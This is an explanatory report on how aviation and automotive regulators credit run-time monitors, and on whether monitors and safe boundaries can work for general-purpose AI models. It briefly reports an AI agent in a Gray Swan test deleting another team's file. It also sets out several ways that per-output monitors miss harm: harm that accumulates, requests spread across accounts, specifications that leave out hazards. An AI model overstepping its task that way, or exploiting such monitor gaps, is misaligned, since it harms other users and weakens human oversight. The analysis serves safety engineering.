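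Collins first sent the FAA a paper describing the network's design, the conditions in which it would operate, how engineers had collected the training data and trained the network, and how well it had performed in tests. The company and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations and recorded the agreement in an issue paper, a document the FAA uses to resolve unusual certification questions on a particular project.

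The FAA therefore approved a means of compliance, which is a method for showing that the network is acceptable. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no run-time monitor in their account of the evidence. They add that the network received no relief from assurance for being part of a larger piece of software. The pilot checks the advice, which helps explain the low level, but a pilot who reads a recommendation is quite different from a verified monitor that blocks unsafe commands.

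The function was also an unusually easy test. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins said at a panel that the function offered no new capability and that "the goal was to test the certification path itself". The work with the FAA still took more than a year. Since the network replaced an existing algorithm, engineers presumably also had a source of correct answers to test it against. They have no such source for most of what people ask a general-purpose AI model to do.

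Other companies do plan to use monitors. Evans reports that Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi company Joby Aviation said at the same panel that learned components need layers of hardware and software that detect faults, alert the pilot and fall back to a safe mode. Joby's autonomy system uses machine learning only for navigation without satellite signals, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Durand also wanted a way to update models without full recertification, but said that regulators and industry still had to define one.

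### EASA's limits on learned components

The FAA worked from individual projects, whereas EASA wrote general guidance first. EASA's concept papers set out what applicants can expect. In the second issue, from 2024, EASA says the objectives are not yet definitive guidance, though applicants can already use them in certification projects.

Bezzecchi and colleagues quote two restrictions from this guidance. EASA will initially accept a learned component only if it contains no items at level A or B and developers trained it offline with supervised learning, meaning on examples labelled with the correct answers. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the caution to limited operational experience and a lack of accepted assurance methods, and say EASA will revisit the restrictions as methods improve.

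EASA also allows no reduction in a learned component's level simply because it sits inside a larger system. This matters for monitors because the conventional route to credit counts the protection that the surrounding system provides. The rule may leave some room for argument over how engineers assign the level in the first place, since they consider the whole system's design when they do so. But an applicant who hoped to put a neural network inside a level A function, surround it with monitors and assure the network only lightly would probably get no further with EASA than with the conventional standards.

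EASA addresses the problem with "learning assurance", which extends conventional assurance to the data and the training process. Applicants must show, for example, that their data suit the conditions of use, that the model performs well on independent data, and that it copes with small disturbances. They must also estimate how far its performance will carry over to new inputs. If a model's internal logic can't be fully explained, EASA expects extra safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that run-time monitors are among the methods being studied as acceptable evidence. EASA therefore sees monitoring as a useful supplement to evidence about the model.

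As in the United States, approval doesn't automatically carry over after a change. A manufacturer that changes the hardware or software the model runs on must analyse the effects and work out which assurance objectives to reassess.

### Rules and research since 2025

In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a step towards turning its guidance into formal rules. EASA (2026) then released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August 2026. It extends the guidance to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It also explores "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. With no pilot to check its output, such a system would have to rely more on automatic safeguards or on stronger evidence about the learned component.

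The FAA and EASA are also helping to write an international standard through a joint committee of SAE International, the American body that publishes ARP4754, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's presentation to the FAA, describes a draft for learned systems that don't change in service. The draft had received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot, and the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026.

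The first issue of the standard only covers items up to level C, so applicants can't use it if their hazard assessment calls for level A or B. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee had not agreed on initial guidance for those levels. The limit applies to the item that contains the learned model, so the standard might cover a level A item if an authority allowed the use of a monitor to reduce that item's level to C. Such a reduction is hard to count on because EASA is reluctant to reduce the levels of learned components.

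SAE International and EUROCAE describe the standard as a way to control development, with objectives for a model's data, training and testing. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA found too much emphasis on process and too little on the finished product. The FAA wanted applicants to measure properties of the deployed model, such as how large its errors are and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. Both sides want evidence about the model, and neither proposes to rely on a monitor instead.

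The FAA has meanwhile paid for research on more dangerous functions. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) evaluates current methods for verifying AI and finds continuing uncertainty about how to certify it with confidence. A second report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), works through a hypothetical level A system that uses neural networks to keep an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Most of the team work for GE Aerospace, and the report is not FAA policy.

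Their safety argument follows the Overarching Properties, a framework the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to the conventional standards. An applicant must show three properties. Intent means the engineers have correctly defined what the system should do. Correctness means the system does it under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means nothing else in the system has an unacceptable effect. In its roadmap, the FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. A monitor could probably do more to support innocuity than the other two properties, since it can stop a harmful output even if no one knows why it occurred.

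In the design, three cameras feed three separate channels. Each channel has a filter that rejects abnormal images and a neural network that estimates the aircraft's position and heading. A flight management system combines the three results and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

Three channels protect the aircraft well against a broken camera, but less well against a weakness in the network. Paul and colleagues report results for a network trained on simulated images from mornings, afternoons, nights and overcast days. Its error score, based on squared errors, was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions and 15.7 at night. If all three channels used this network, they would all become less accurate at night. The filters could help only if they recognised the difficult images as abnormal, which they may not do because the training data included ordinary night images.

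Paul and colleagues assume level A whether or not a human can override the autopilot, because a failure could be catastrophic either way. During a landing, a supervisor might have only seconds to notice and correct an error, so the ability to override helps much less than in the cruise-altitude function, where the pilot has plenty of time to ignore bad advice.

### Which risks can earn credit

The runway system also shows a limit on the credit a monitor can earn. Paul and colleagues rate both steering the aircraft wrongly and not steering it at all as catastrophic failures. A monitor that detected every wrong output and switched the network off would therefore earn no credit under DO-178C, because nothing would then be steering the aircraft. To earn credit, the applicant would need a fallback that can keep the aircraft on the runway, and would have to explain to the FAA why that fallback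 wasn't the primary system.

| Function | Wrong output | Loss of the function | Credit a monitor could earn under the conventional rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise-altitude advice | Minor | Minor at most | Almost none, since the function is already at level D |
| Learned navigation near hills | Catastrophic | Minor, if the fallback climbs away | A reduction from level A to level C |
| Steering after touchdown | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | None, unless the fallback can steer |

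Monitors are therefore most valuable for functions that are dangerous when they go wrong but can be stopped safely. This is true of some uses of AI. If a monitor stops an AI agent from sending a suspicious payment, the customer usually just has to wait. But stopping an agent halfway through reconfiguring a hospital's network may be as harmful as letting it continue, as with the aircraft on the runway.

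For drones, authorities can also give credit for keeping the aircraft away from people, because that reduces the harm from almost any failure on board. An AI regulator could similarly require less evidence for a model that works only on copies of data and can't affect anything outside a test system.

Regulators have given run-time assurance much less credit for learned components on crewed aircraft. The FAA accepted Collins's network because its errors would have minor effects and the company supplied evidence about the network itself. EASA excluded the two highest levels at the outset, and US work on level A was still at the research stage in July 2026. Neither authority's plans for learned components include the central idea of F3269-21, accepting a monitor in place of evidence about the component.

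## How automotive regulators and standards have treated it

Car makers have used run-time monitors for decades, and their main safety standard can give a monitor more credit than aviation's does. That standard was developed around components such as engines and airbags, where a monitor needs only a few simple measurements, and self-driving cars are a harder case.

### The monitor in the engine computer

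When electronics replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine, engineers had to make sure that a software error couldn't make a car speed up by itself. A group of German car makers agreed on a common design, the E-Gas monitoring concept, which became widespread in petrol and diesel cars. It has three levels:

1. Level 1 is the engine control software. It reads the pedal and other sensors, works out how much torque (turning force) the engine should produce, and controls the throttle, fuel and ignition.
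2. Level 2 monitors that software. It makes a simpler calculation of the most torque the driver could be asking for, and compares this with an estimate of what the engine is producing. If the engine is producing too much, level 2 limits it, for example by cutting off fuel.
3. Level 3 monitors the computer. A separate chip keeps sending test questions to the main processor. If the answers are wrong or late, the chip can cut power to the throttle.

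Level 3 is necessary because levels 1 and 2 run on the same processor, so a hardware fault could disable the monitor along with the software it checks.

The safe boundary here is the permitted torque. Level 2 checks only whether the car might accelerate more than the driver wants, not whether the engine software has chosen the best setting for fuel economy or emissions. It can be simple because pedal position and engine speed are easy to measure, and because reducing torque is nearly always safer than producing too much.

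### Splitting a requirement between two parts

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could cause harm, and how easily people could avoid that harm. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. D is the most demanding level, whereas in aviation A is. Below A is QM, for "quality management", which requires only ordinary good practice.

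ISO (2011) devoted Part 9 of the standard's first edition to analyses based on these levels, including decomposition. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that engineers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones, each sufficient to achieve the safety goal, and assign them to independent parts of the system. Each part may then have a lower level than the original requirement. Engineers can split an ASIL D requirement into C and A, B and B, or D and QM.

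The last option suits a monitor. Automotive SPIN's *Experience with ASIL Decomposition* (2011) gives the example of a function that is dangerous only if it activates above a certain speed. Suppose it is the electric sliding door of a van, and engineers have rated the door opening on the move as ASIL D. They could divide the requirement like this:

| Part | Requirement | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller that runs the door software | Never send the "open" signal while the van is moving | QM(D) |
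| Separate hardware circuit | Block the "open" signal while the van is moving | ASIL D(D) |

The letter in brackets is the level of the original requirement. *ASILデコンポジション (2)*, an article by the Japanese consultancy FS Micro, works through a similar allocation. The circuit can be fairly simple, and the manufacturer can reuse its existing microcontroller software without paying for functional safety development.

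This works only if the two parts are independent, meaning that a failure in one must not cause the other to fail and no single cause may disable both. If the circuit got the van's speed from the microcontroller, for example, a wrong speed value could lead the software to open the door and also stop the circuit from keeping it shut. Both parts would then have to meet ASIL D.

Under the conventional aviation rules, a function that could cause a catastrophe can't go below level C, however good its monitor is. ISO 26262, however, lets the complex part drop to QM, which carries no safety-specific requirements, so for this one hazard it comes close to the strong form of monitor certification.

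The exception is narrow. Engineers must still integrate and test the two parts together at the original level, and they must know enough about the microcontroller to show that it can't interfere with the circuit. The credit also applies to only one hazard at a time. The same software might close the door on a child's hand, and a circuit that measures only the van's speed wouldn't prevent that. Similarly, an engineer who wanted to treat an AI agent as QM would need a separate guard for each kind of serious harm the agent could cause.

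### Hazards without a fault

Decomposition deals with malfunctions, but a self-driving car can crash without one if its logic leads to a bad decision. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) distinguishes functional safety from nominal safety, which is whether the car makes safe decisions when all its hardware and software work as designed.

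A second standard, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". For example, a camera might work as specified but fail to show a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as falling asleep while a driver assistance feature is steering.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody can list the unknown scenarios, so the search relies heavily on testing, which has the limits that RAND's mileage calculation illustrates.

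These hazards also make a simple monitor less useful. If sun glare keeps the main system from detecting a pedestrian, a monitor that checks for broken components will miss the problem because nothing is broken. To prevent the collision, the monitor would have to detect the pedestrian itself, which may take perception as sophisticated as the main system's. Certified control, the MIT design described earlier, only partly avoids this problem.

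### A formula for a safe distance

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors at Mobileye, a driver assistance company, wanted a definition of safe driving that engineers could verify mathematically. They derived their definition, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from five rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't assume others will give you right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can without causing another.

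Under RSS, a car should never cause an accident and should allow for reasonable mistakes by others. It may still be in an accident, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't prevent one of them from swerving into it. The safe boundary in RSS therefore depends partly on a social judgement about what drivers may expect of one another, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base on the legal duty to take reasonable care.

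The simplest case is one car following another in the same lane. RSS assumes that the front car may suddenly brake, but no harder than a set limit. The rear car might accelerate until it responds, and then brakes at no less than a set minimum rate. The shortest safe distance between them is:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ (2b) − v₂² ÷ (2B)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v₁, v₂ | Speeds of the rear and front cars |
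| ρ | Response time of the rear car |
| a | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time |
| b | Gentlest braking of the rear car after that |
| B | Hardest braking expected of the front car |

The first two terms give the distance the rear car travels before it responds. The third is the rear car's braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

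Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of half a second. Let the rear car accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared and brake at 4 or more, and let the front car brake at up to 8:

d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres

If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must make the "proper response", which is to accelerate no harder than a during the response time and then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or it stops. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't brake harder than B or drive backwards. Every period of danger begins with enough distance for the rear car to stop in time, so one proof covers them all.

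The car can calculate its response to each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit, which keeps the calculation manageable in heavy traffic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs of the rules for cars in the same lane, travelling either in the same direction or towards each other.

RSS doesn't depend on how the rest of the car works, so engineers can use it as a monitor around a planner they can't verify. The monitor uses RSS's safe distance as its boundary and falls back to RSS's proper response when the car crosses that boundary.

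### Assumptions about other drivers and about perception

The proof depends on values that someone has to choose. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops 5 metres sooner, and the rear car could hit it. Assuming that the front car might stop instantly would increase the safe distance to 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because cars would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, which would make normal traffic impossible. They want regulators to set the values.

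In 2022 the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published IEEE 2846, a standard that addresses part of this problem. Intel, which owned Mobileye, had proposed RSS as a starting point. The standard lists the assumptions a safety model must make in common situations, such as how hard the vehicle ahead might brake or how fast a pedestrian might move. It doesn't set numerical values for them or require developers to use RSS.

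Small changes to those values can change the safe distance a lot. At 60 km/h, the example's values give a safe distance of 32.6 metres. If a regulator assumed that the rear car could always brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the distance would fall to 18.9 metres. The UN's rules for automated lane keeping set a minimum of 26.7 metres at that speed.

Road conditions can also change faster than a car's assumptions about them. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), which reports on a project to validate and improve RSS, notes that conditions can make a situation unsafe even though every vehicle has followed the rules. If the front car in the 43-metre example has just crossed a patch of ice, and the rear car is now on it and can brake only half as hard, the rear car suddenly needs a gap of 101 metres. Engineers could always allow for ice, but cars would then leave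 enormous gaps on dry roads. The project instead divided driving conditions into narrow categories with different assumptions, which requires the car to identify its current category correctly.

A more basic objection is that RSS needs correct measurements. If the car doesn't detect a motorcycle, it can't use the formula to keep a safe distance from it. The proof covers only decisions about objects the car has detected, so it doesn't cover perception failures such as missing a pedestrian in low sun.

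Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer that a car can have separate sensing systems, with at least two independent ones able to detect any object. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving could then support a target of 10^-9 deaths per hour. The rule of three shows roughly why. If each of two systems runs for 100,000 hours without a dangerous error, its error rate is probably below 3 in 100,000 hours. If their errors are independent, both will fail in the same hour less than about once per billion hours.

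The weak point is the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Heavy rain can affect cameras and lidar at the same time, and an unusual object may be hard for both to recognise. As with the multi-version programs that Knight and Leveson tested, the true rate of joint errors could be far higher than the product of the separate error rates.

### What the UN and the European Union require

In many countries, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before manufacturers can sell it. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, where a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. According to the United Nations treaty record, the regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties. It first limited the system to 60 km/h, but a later amendment raised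 the limit to 130 km/h.

The regulation requires some parts of run-time assurance. The system must continuously check itself for failures. When it reaches a situation it can't handle, it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, a fallback that usually brings the car to a stop.

But the authority also assesses how well the system drives. The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes at full force. If another car cuts in while travelling 10 metres per second more slowly, the system must avoid a collision when about 1.2 seconds or more remain before impact and the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The manufacturer demonstrates compliance through an inspection of its safety approach and tests on a track and public roads.

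The European Union has had rules for vehicles that need no driver since 2022. European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) bases approval on five things:

1. The traffic scenarios that the vehicle has to handle, including failures and rare dangerous situations
2. An assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept and an audit of how the company manages safety
3. Tests of the most relevant scenarios
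4. Evidence that any simulations the manufacturer relies on are credible
5. A system for reporting how the vehicles perform in service

The safety concept describes how the vehicle stays safe both when something fails and when nothing does. A manufacturer may choose a separate backup system, among other designs, but must then explain how the vehicle switches to it, what checks are built in and how far the backup remains effective. The authority also simulates faults in individual units to see how the vehicle reacts. None of these provisions lets a manufacturer supply less evidence about the driving software because it has added a monitor.

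The European Commission suggests a target of no more than one death in 10 million hours of operation, and a numerical target is unusual for rules of this kind. A manufacturer could use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar human-driven transport. Showing the suggested rate by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, so manufacturers would have to rely mostly on other evidence.

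Until March 2026, a manufacturer could register at most 1,500 vehicles of each approved type a year under the EU's scheme. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared for this limit to be lifted for automated valet parking only, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. At such speeds a car can stop almost at once, so stopping is an unusually dependable fallback. The Commission still added requirements. Parking systems must avoid colliding with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in their path, and must pass extra tests, such as stopping for the smallest relevant object behind a curve or on a ramp.

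### The new UN regulation

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted matching rules under two treaties. The first, from 1958, lets a manufacturer that gets a vehicle approved in one member country sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China don't belong to that treaty and took part under the second, from 1998.

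The version for the 1958 treaty, UN Regulation No. 185, wasn't yet in force at the start of December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. An official told the news agency AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

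The new rules rely heavily on a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that they set no single performance figure for the manufacturer to meet. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting said the rules depend more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

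A manufacturer could therefore build its argument largely around a monitor and a fallback, but it would still have to show that the system can drive. The version for the 1998 treaty, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires simulations, track tests and real-world tests, as well as a safety case covering the entire driving task. The manufacturer must also keep monitoring and reporting on its vehicles after deployment.

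### Britain and the United States

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise self-driving vehicles. An authorised vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and the government's safety principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and regulators can investigate incidents and suspend an authorisation. As of June 2025, the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. Authorisation depends on how the vehicle drives, and the Act has no separate route for vehicles with good monitors.

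In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, rather than obtaining type approval from a federal regulator. The standards cover areas such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but not how well an automated system drives. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and it can investigate defects and seek recalls. Some states also require permits.

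NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the agency asked for comments on possible chapters, including ones on safety cases and safety management, in a July 2026 notice. Comments are open until July 2027.

| Rules | Evidence before use | Checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Inspection of the safety approach, track tests and road tests | The manufacturer must manage safety throughout the system's life |
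| UN Regulation No. 185, not yet in force | Safety case, safety management, simulations, track tests and road tests | Monitoring and reporting |
| EU 2022/1426 | Assessment of the safety concept, company audit, scenarios and tests | Reporting to authorities |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024, not yet fully in effect | Government authorisation based on the vehicle's ability to drive safely and legally | Monitoring, investigations and possible suspension |
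| US federal law | The manufacturer's own certification, with no approval of how the system drives | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |

None of these authorities approves a vehicle based on its monitor alone. The UN, EU and UK rules all require evidence about how the vehicle drives. In the United States, a company could deploy a car whose safety depended entirely on a monitor if state rules allowed it, but only because no federal authority approves how cars drive.

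These rules don't set how much certification credit a monitor earns either. A manufacturer can use a monitor to strengthen its safety case, and the authority decides how persuasive that evidence is. This resembles the weak form of monitor certification, but without a fixed reduction in requirements like the one in ISO 26262. An AI regulator that copied these rules would test the whole system and ask companies for reports from actual use and a safety case, with the monitor as one part of the safety argument.

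### When the fallback caused the injury

Most of these rules call for a car in trouble to reach a safe stop. In October 2023, a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, seriously injured a woman in San Francisco while attempting such a stop. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

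On the evening of 2 October, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour before stopping again.

Exponent found that the car had detected a collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. Cruise's software was designed to move the car out of traffic after many side impacts, so that it wouldn't block the road or get hit again. The car had also lost track of the woman, although one of its cameras showed her legs. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and wouldn't have driven on without investigating.

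The car carried out a fallback that its designers intended for a different kind of crash. Choosing between staying still and pulling over required identifying what the car had hit and where the person was, and its perception system had failed at both. Always stopping in place would have avoided the second injury, but could be dangerous on a railway crossing or in fast traffic.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. In its recall report to NHTSA, it estimated that without the update, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, it would take 30 million miles without such a crash to rule out even the higher rate. Engineers had a better chance of finding the problem in advance by asking what the fallback would do if someone were under the car.

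The EU's rules, already in force at the time, might not have prevented it. After an accident, the vehicle must aim to stop and to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which should end in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. It can't resume normal operation until self-checks or an operator confirm that it is safe. These requirements don't specify whether a car that has just stopped in a traffic lane should stay there or pull over.

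The crash also showed a weakness of relying on company reports. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty because its first crash reports had described the collision but left out that the car then dragged the woman along the road.

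## Whether a safe boundary can be written for a general-purpose model

Engineers can state the safe boundary of an aircraft or a car in metres and seconds. Sensors measure the position and speed of the delivery drone in the earlier example, and known physics determines where the drone will be a moment later.

A general-purpose AI model mostly produces text. A monitor can read that text exactly, while a satellite receiver can only estimate a drone's position, but there are no equivalents of the laws of physics for predicting what the text will lead to. The same paragraph about fertiliser could help a farmer or supply a missing step to someone building a bomb, and a monitor can't tell which from the paragraph alone.

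Engineers can sometimes protect a system without a detailed model of it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe "viability domains", regions of operation in which a system stays safe, and say a few outside measurements can be enough to define one. A vet can monitor an animal's health by its temperature, breathing and heart rate, and a reactor's protection system relies on a few readings of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity. Someone writing a boundary for an AI model would have to find measurements that track harm equally well.

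### Candidate boundaries

The table lists some candidates, starting with those that a program can check most easily.

| Boundary | What the monitor has to observe | When the harm occurs | Outside facts that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending stays under a cap | Each payment or commitment, and the running total | When the money leaves the account | None beyond the account's records |
| The agent changes only certain files | The file's location and the operation | When the file changes | Whether anyone still needs the file |
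| The agent contacts only certain network addresses | The destination of each connection | When the data arrive, or later | What the receiving site does with the data |
| No DNA orders that match listed pathogens | The sequence | After synthesis, when someone uses the DNA | Whether sequences missing from the list are dangerous |
| No help with a biological weapon | The whole exchange, and ideally the user's other requests | Possibly months or years later | The user's identity, aims, skills and other sources |
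| No manipulation | The words and their effect on the person | Gradually, as beliefs or choices change | What is true, and what the person knows and wants |
| No subtly flawed research | The data, code and reasoning | When someone relies on the result | The right answer, which may be unknown |

A spending cap is the closest equivalent to the drone's fence. If an agent has spent s and the limit is L, the monitor allows a payment x only if s + x ≤ L. But the monitor also needs an equivalent of the drone's braking distance. Suppose the cap is $1,000 and the agent has spent $700. The first $40 monthly payment on a one-year contract would pass the test, but the full contract costs $480 and would take the total to $1,180. The monitor therefore has to count commitments as well as payments.

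File permissions are just as easy to enforce, but they separate harmful actions from harmless ones less reliably. The agent in Gray Swan's test that deleted another team's file needed permission to delete files to do its job, so a monitor enforcing those permissions would not have blocked the deletion. A better rule might let the agent move files to an archive but not delete them, which would make its mistakes reversible without requiring the monitor to identify which files matter.

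Network limits have a similar gap. Programmers often need sites where anyone can publish, such as public code repositories, and an agent could leak confidential data through one of these without contacting a forbidden address.

These three boundaries limit an agent's means, whatever it is trying to do. They can cap some kinds of damage, since an agent that controls $1,000 can't spend $1 million. They also hold whichever model is connected, as the strong form of monitor certification requires.

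DNA orders are an intermediate case, because a program can compare an order with a list of known pathogens, but deciding whether an arbitrary sequence is harmful is far harder. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), notes that a sequence might encode a new virus, or someone might insert it into human cells. He argues that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating several years of activity in a whole human body. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A reader replied that the proposals Dickson was criticising included narrower guarantees, such as synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. A boundary against listed pathogens is possible even if one against all harmful DNA isn't.

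### Harm that happens after the conversation

A drone's monitor can wait to intervene until the drone reaches the fence, but a monitor that checks advice has to allow or block it before the user sees it, because it can't control what the user does next. The boundary must therefore include a prediction about events that may happen months later in a laboratory the monitor can't observe. A user can also spread a dangerous project over several accounts or several companies' models, so that no single conversation looks alarming. A legitimate user and a dangerous one may send identical requests, as in the earlier example of attack code.

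People can still agree on rules for such cases. Geoffrey Irving's *Reflections on AISI* (2026), about his work at the UK's AI Security Institute, says that developers agree on the details of the threat from biological misuse and have deployed defences, so the institute can concentrate on trying to break them. But he says experts disagree widely about how plausible loss of human control over AI is and what form it would take. A regulator could therefore write a policy on biological advice now, though applying it would take judgement about meaning and context. For loss of control, the regulator would first have to decide what it was trying to prevent.

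Manipulation is harder to define. Dickson considers a monitor meant to stop a chatbot from producing misinformation. The user might post the reply on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to someone, so the monitor's designers can't know whose beliefs they need to model. True statements and genuine photographs can also mislead when taken out of context, so checking facts wouldn't be enough.

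Scale adds another difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale, even if no user is malicious. A slight bias in how a chatbot describes a political party might be harmless in one conversation but matter across 100 million. A monitor that checks each reply separately would allow them all, because each is harmless on its own.

How well a boundary for research can be checked depends on the field. A proof checker can confirm every step of a formal mathematical proof, so people need to check only that the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask. A drug trial might be flawed because the researchers recruited unusually healthy patients. The data and calculations could still be consistent with each other, so a monitor with access only to those would miss the problem.

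### Eight steps and a missing environment

A safe boundary is normally the product of a long process. Bloomfield and Rushby summarise it in eight steps, with an autopilot as their main example:

1. **Environment.** Engineers describe the system's surroundings, including the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and the ways they fail, and the people involved.
2. **System requirements.** They state what effect the system should have on those surroundings, such as keeping the aircraft's altitude within a certain range.
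3. **Hazard analysis.** They look for ways in which the requirements and the environment could combine to cause harm, such as the nose dropping without a command.
4. **Safety requirements.** They set limits on behaviour and failure rates, and may require that no single fault can cause a catastrophe.
5. **Requirements validation.** They check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, and go back whenever a safeguard introduces a new one.
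6. **System specification.** They describe how the system will work, and report any further hazards they discover.
7. **Implementation and verification.** They build the system and show that it meets its safety requirements, either by analysing it beforehand or by monitoring it during operation.
8. **Assurance case.** They argue that all this work justifies the overall safety claim, so that someone can decide whether to put the system into service.

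The first five steps produce the safe boundary, and the monitor that enforces it belongs to step 7. Bloomfield and Rushby say that machine learning makes steps 6 and 7 difficult, and run-time assurance is one way to address that.

Foundation models also make steps 1 to 5 difficult. Developers intend them as components for many applications and typically don't know where customers will use them or what other safeguards will surround them. Hazards are in the environment, so nobody can identify them until the environment is defined. A monitor can't fill this gap. The gap is serious because Bloomfield and Rushby trace the failures of modern aircraft to the requirements rather than to verification.

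When a hospital pharmacist asks a software tool for the highest safe dose of a sedative, the main hazards are a wrong answer and no answer. When someone asks a public chatbot the same question, they might be planning to harm themselves. A rule against giving doses would reduce the risk in the chatbot but create one in the hospital.

A developer could assume the worst about the environment. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is plausible and see it in the commitments AI companies made around a 2024 summit in Seoul, which concentrate on hostile users and catastrophic outcomes. But they object that nobody explained how the companies chose those hazards. Other studies of healthcare, law and education find quite different hazards.

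Nuclear engineers make worst-case assumptions more systematically. They define "design basis events", such as the largest credible tsunami, and design the plant to withstand them. Tsunamis vary in size, so a plant that can withstand the largest can normally withstand the rest. AI applications vary in so many ways that Bloomfield and Rushby doubt anyone could easily list enough events to cover them. They recommend taking representative applications through all eight steps, which would produce a boundary for each of those applications but not for the model.

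### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious reply is that engineers could describe the environment mathematically. David Dalrymple and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), propose a family of systems with three parts:

- A safety specification defines the property that the AI system must satisfy.
- A world model predicts what would happen as a result of a given output from the AI.
- A verifier checks whether the output would satisfy the specification, according to the world model.

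In a typical design, the AI proposes a plan, and a gatekeeper lets it proceed only if the verifier can show that it is safe enough. The world model predicts the effects of an output, which the text alone does not show. A run-time monitor then compares events with these predictions. If they diverge, the system switches to a trusted backup.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the proposal as an exception to the weak methods they found in other AI safety frameworks. However, they say it covers only steps 1, 4 and 7 of their process, and they consider steps 3, 5 and 8 the most difficult and prone to failure. A verifier could prove that a plan satisfies the specification even if the specification left out an important hazard.

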